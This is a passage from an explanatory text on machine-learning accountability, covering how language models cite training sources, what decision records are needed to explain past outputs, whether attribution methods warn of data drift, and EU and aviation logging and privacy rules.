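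More rounds of training made the model better at recognising documents but worse at citing them. When given a complete fictional document, the model trained with titles at the end of documents named the correct title 27.0% of the time, rising to 74.6% after more training. When asked to name the source of its own answer, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing achieved 54.2% on this second task, so testing only whether a model has memorised its labels would have led a developer to choose the wrong training method.

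### What a model's citation means

Khalifa and colleagues describe the cited document as the one from which the model acquired its knowledge. This is a fair description of their experiment, because the people were invented and each fact appeared in only one document. In a real corpus, many documents can state the same fact, and the training rewards the model for citing one that supports the answer, whether or not that document influenced it. The model that Huang and colleagues used had almost certainly seen much of Wikipedia before their experiment began, so it may have learned a fact during its original training and cited an article that it saw again later. Only the fictional documents rule this out, because they were written after the model's original training, and the share of correct citations was lowest for them.

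Such a citation still helps a reader check an answer, and the model can give it without searching. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, in which the model searches a collection and then cites what it finds. Searching gave better citations when the search worked well, but otherwise the model cited better from memory.

Citation tests must also distinguish a document that supports an answer from one that only covers the same subject. *DataDignity* (2026) does this by adding decoy documents that keep the topic of a real source but omit the facts needed for the answer. It ranks documents from outside the model instead of asking the model to cite them. When the researchers disguised the questions, for example as role-play, a ranking method trained for the task placed the right source in the top ten results an average of 13.2 percentage points more often than the best ordinary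 search did.

For data other than text, it is unclear what a citation should point to. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) notes that an answer may rest on a subset of a dataset or on a query result, and that the data may change afterwards. A citation should also credit the data's creators and curators, which a link to a supporting page may not do. Influence scores don't yet provide such references. They can rank a million rows of a table, but someone still has to decide whether to cite a row, the table or the version of the database the developer copied it from, and that decision depends on records made when the data entered the training set.

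## Labelling field data and explaining behaviour in use

To explain a past decision, people need records of the decision as well as of the training data. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples refused an applicant who earned €30,000 and had missed two payments. The lender then retrained its model, which changed the constant in the formula from −1 to −1.1. A year later, the applicant asks what income would have been enough. The correct answer is €50,000, but a lender that kept only the new model would calculate €52,500.

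Other gaps in the records undermine other explanations:

| Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Input | Attributions and counterfactuals, because nobody can run the case again |
| Model version | Any explanation computed later, because it describes a different model |
| Preprocessing | Explanations in terms of what the person actually supplied |
| Device or site | Tests for shortcuts such as the metal token |
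| Time | Linking a rise in errors to an event such as a software update |
| Output | Checking that a rerun gives the original result |
| The human's action | Any account of the system's role, since a person may have overruled it |
| Eventual outcome | Any judgement of whether the decision was right |

The effect of preprocessing on an explanation is easy to overlook. Suppose the lender's software replaces a blank income with the average, €40,000. If the attribution uses the same average as its baseline, income scores zero and the missed payments seem to account for the whole refusal. The explanation doesn't show the applicant that the income field was blank.

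Rerunning an old decision is a good test of the records. If the stored input, preprocessing and model version don't reproduce the stored output, something is missing from the records. For a language model, the input includes the developer's instructions and any documents the model retrieved. An exact rerun also needs the random numbers used to choose each token.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated fatal rear-end collisions in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, it says, the striking car was a 2022 Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode. Its *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) states that neither crash record shows any braking or steering, by the driver or the system, in the moments before impact. These sparse records show what the system did, but not whether it failed to detect the vehicle ahead or detected it and did not respond. An investigator would need the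 system's intermediate outputs, such as its list of detected objects, to tell these two failures apart.

The NTSB's list of safety issues includes the lack of federal requirements for data recording and manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes involving partial automation. A manufacturer that doesn't hear about a crash can't label its records with that outcome. The list also includes alcohol-impaired driving, which better logs would not have addressed.

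### Comparing field data with training data

Before comparing numbers, a developer has to check that the labels in the two datasets mean the same thing. Medical scanners store details of each image in a header, using a standard format called DICOM. *The Protocol Genome* (Joseph, 2025) lists header fields that affect how an image looks, including the scanner's manufacturer and model, the tube voltage and the slice thickness. Voltages are easy to compare, but the name of the scanning protocol is free text, so two hospitals may describe the same procedure differently. Joseph also gives missing values their own code so that a blank isn't read as "no".

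The developer can then compare the share of each group and the accuracy within it. In this example, the accuracy for each type of scanner is the same in the field as on test images from the training hospitals:

| Scanner | Accuracy | Share of test images | Share of field images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Portable | 70% | 20% | 60% |

Overall accuracy falls from 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% to 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78%, although the model performs exactly as well as before on each type of scanner. In general, the change in overall accuracy is the sum of two effects:

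mix effect = Σ (q − p) × a,

within-group effect = Σ q × (b − a).

Here p and q are a group's shares of the test and field data, a and b are the model's accuracy on that group in each, and the sums run over all groups. In the example, the mix effect is −8 points and the within-group effect is zero. The hospital is seeing different patients, and the developer should try to improve the model on portable scanners, where it was always weaker.

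A within-group effect is harder to interpret. It may be a mix effect on a finer scale, for instance if more of the portable images now come from intensive care, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes may have changed. The developer can investigate by comparing cases with similar inputs. If 30% of such patients were labelled as having pneumonia in the training data and 45% are now, either the relationship or the labelling has changed. Labelling software like Mount Sinai's, which counted a possible pneumonia as a positive case, could produce this rise without any change in the patients.

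Attributions come last because they help explain differences that the earlier comparisons found. They need a fixed baseline, because updating it can hide a shift in the data. Suppose the average income of the lender's applicants falls from €40,000 in the training data to €35,000 in the field. With the training average as the baseline, the average SHAP value for income is 0.04 × (35 − 40) = −0.2. If the developer updates the baseline to the field average, the average SHAP value becomes zero.

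### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Comparing a model's errors requires knowing the outcomes, and many arrive late. Suppose 10% of a lender's loans eventually default, but only 2% do so within six months. If the lender counts all other six-month-old loans as repaid, its borrowers will seem much safer than before. It should mark those outcomes as unknown and compare the loans with training loans at the same age. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), such delays make accuracy-based monitoring better suited to periodic audits than to real-time warnings.

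Other outcomes never occur because the model's decision prevents them. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. The lender can calculate from its records that 95% of its approvals were right. If 280 of the 400 people it refused would also have repaid, only 690 of its 1,000 decisions (69%) were right, but the lender can't calculate this from its records.

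The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 40 such loans, about 28 borrowers would repay and 12 would default, so the estimated repayment rate would be 70%, give or take 14 percentage points. Whether that estimate is worth 12 defaults depends on the size of the loans and how much defaulting would harm the borrowers. A hospital has the same problem if doctors order a confirming scan only for patients the model flags, though scanning a few unflagged patients at random may be easier to justify.

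### Labels that follow the model, and codes that change meaning

People who label field data after seeing the model's output partly copy it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a model finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 50 others. It has made 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93%. If the radiologists who record the diagnoses see the output first and accept half of its mistakes, only 35 will appear as errors, and the measured accuracy will be 96.5%. This is a realistic concern, given how much biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Measuring the true accuracy requires some radiologists to read a random sample without seeing the output, and records that show who had seen it.

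A code can also stay the same while its meaning changes. A hospital may replace the scanner in Room 3 and keep labelling images "Room 3". Random errors in site labels make differences between sites harder to see, but an outdated code makes the new scanner's errors look like a decline in the old one. The serial number and software version that the scanner writes into the image header are safer than a code that staff type in.

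Changing what a field on a form means can cause the same problem. If the lender's "missed payments" field used to cover one year and now covers two, someone who misses one payment a year will have a 2 in that field instead of a 1, and their score will fall by half a point. An attribution would correctly show that missed payments now lower scores more, and the lender might wrongly conclude that it was attracting riskier applicants.

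All these faults get worse if the developer retrains the model on field labels. In the pneumonia example, the 35 mistakes that the radiologists accepted would enter the training set as correct answers. If the test set were labelled in the same way, the new model would be scored as correct for repeating them. The lender's new model would learn nothing about the people the old one refused. Suppose loan officers approved some applicants for reasons missing from the file, such as a convincing conversation. The approved applicants with missed payments would then be safer than their records suggest, and the new model would learn to give missed payments too little weight.

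It is better to record how each label arose and keep an independently labelled test set than to remove all field data from training. Removing the data would avoid this problem, but the model would fall behind real changes. The label records would also help with training data attribution. If the examples that most influenced a wrong diagnosis were labelled by radiologists who had seen an earlier model's output, the developer would have good reason to recheck those labels.

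### Whether explanations give early warning

Since outcomes arrive late, developers would like a warning sign that doesn't depend on them. They could watch for changes in a model's attributions, but these are computed from the model and its inputs, so they can miss a change in outcomes. If the same kinds of people apply for loans but a recession makes them less likely to repay, the model's errors increase while its inputs, outputs and attributions stay the same, so no monitor that uses only these three can detect the change.

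Attributions may not show that the inputs have changed. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) altered the test data for several classifiers and compared the features SHAP ranked as most important before and after the change. On one artificial dataset, a classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features stayed in the same order.

They also tested a natural shift by applying models trained on US household spending from 2017 to 2019 to data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. One model's AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.845, and its top five features kept their order. Another model's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.829, and only two of its top five features kept their places. The shift was therefore visible in only one of the two models' explanations.

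Zafar and colleagues' most worrying result concerns COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. After they altered the age and race columns, the model wrongly flagged 70.39% of non-reoffenders in the protected group, up from 37.84%, and 36.17% in the privileged group, up from 10.17%. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. Age was not among SHAP's top five features before or after the change, so an auditor who checked only those features would not have noticed the change.

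A simpler check, counting how many people the model flagged in each group, would probably have revealed the change without explanations or data on who reoffended. False alarms can rise this much with so little loss of accuracy only if the model also flags many more of the people who do reoffend. If half of the protected group reoffended, the figures imply the model flagged about 52% of the group before the change and 80% after it.

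Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several signals, including a classifier trained to distinguish field inputs from training inputs. Their combined system issued an audit alert in all 22 tests, including one in which the AUC didn't change. They did not test it on data without a shift, so its false alarm rate is unknown. They acknowledge that too many alerts could tire the people who receive them.

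*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tested whether attributions change before a model fails. The models classify networks, such as groups of linked Bitcoin transactions. Each model outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time, and in the main tests a model failed when it fell short of that rate.

Heatmaps can give early warning of a drop in accuracy when a model has two ways to reach the right answer. For example, the earlier classifier could recognise a hospital from either the metal token or the scanner's border. If the hospital phases out the token, the heatmaps shift to the border while accuracy holds. Accuracy drops only when a new scanner removes the border too, and the warning period is the time between the two changes.

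In simulations of 130 time steps, attributions gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 steps for four kinds of gradual change, but no warning of a sudden change. The warning depended on the model having a fallback. When the researchers gradually removed linked accounts or other nodes, the median warning was 29 steps for models that could work without the first pattern.

However, simpler monitors did about as well. When each alarm was set to ignore harmless changes, comparing the number of links per node gave a median warning of 8 steps, against 3 for the main attribution signal. When the background links became denser, the models failed in all 30 runs. The main attribution signal missed every failure, while two simpler monitors caught 100% and 97% of them.

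In real Bitcoin data with artificial changes added, the main attribution signal raised no false alarms in 15 stable runs, while the simpler monitors raised them in two or three of the 15. The attribution signal gave a median warning of 27 steps, and the simpler monitors warned 30 to 32 steps ahead. The researchers used the true labels to balance the test batches, which nobody could do in ordinary use. When a darknet market suddenly closed, a real event in the data, no monitor that worked without labels gave a warning.

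On this evidence, attributions are a useful addition to simpler monitors but a poor replacement for them. They may be more valuable for finding the cause after an alarm. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP values for this purpose in supply-chain forecasting, and reports that these changes guided repairs better than forecast errors alone.

### Logging rules in Europe

The AI Act's main logging duty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. As *Record-keeping* notes, the Act doesn't specify which data to record for these purposes.

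The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Logs for these systems must include at least the period of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include inputs that produced no match, so an investigator could study false matches but might have no record of the people the system missed. This is the same problem of selective outcomes that the lender has.

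The storage rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for a loan that defaults after 18 months.

Both duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other postponed rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

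The European Committee for Standardization (CEN)'s draft standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, entered its formal comment stage in May 2026 and may still change. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires its provider to keep logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without storing the full input, but nobody could then use it to compute a counterfactual.

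Aviation guidance is closer to what an explanation needs. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after operations. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does. It supports the operator's safety monitoring, the designer's checks for problems such as drift, and accident investigation.

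Investigators should be able to use the records to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where cooperation between the system and its user failed. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. EASA also asks for tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse and, on aircraft, for memory that survives a crash.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

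### What detailed records cost in privacy

A log that can be used to explain every decision also contains detailed records about everyone the system has assessed and the staff who use it. Removing names only partly solves this problem, and it can make the explanations less useful. A common way to protect patients, which Joseph uses, is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the time between the patient's scans, but developers can no longer see whether errors rose in the week a scanner was replaced. Recording the scanner's software version before shifting the dates would preserve much of that information.

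Group comparisons are harder because they may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. A 2026 addition to the EU's AI Act lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the bias returns after a later update, they may have to collect the data again. Keeping totals for each group, such as the number of errors, would at least allow a later comparison, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from the totals.

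Keeping full records for a random 5% of cases would usually be enough to monitor groups, and would expose far fewer people. But the lender could then no longer reconstruct its decisions for 95% of refused applicants, which would weaken their ability to contest them. A reasonable compromise is to keep every full record until the deadline for a challenge has passed, then keep a random sample until the outcomes are known, and after that keep only totals. The lender would also have to keep each version of the model for as long as it keeps any record of a decision that version made.
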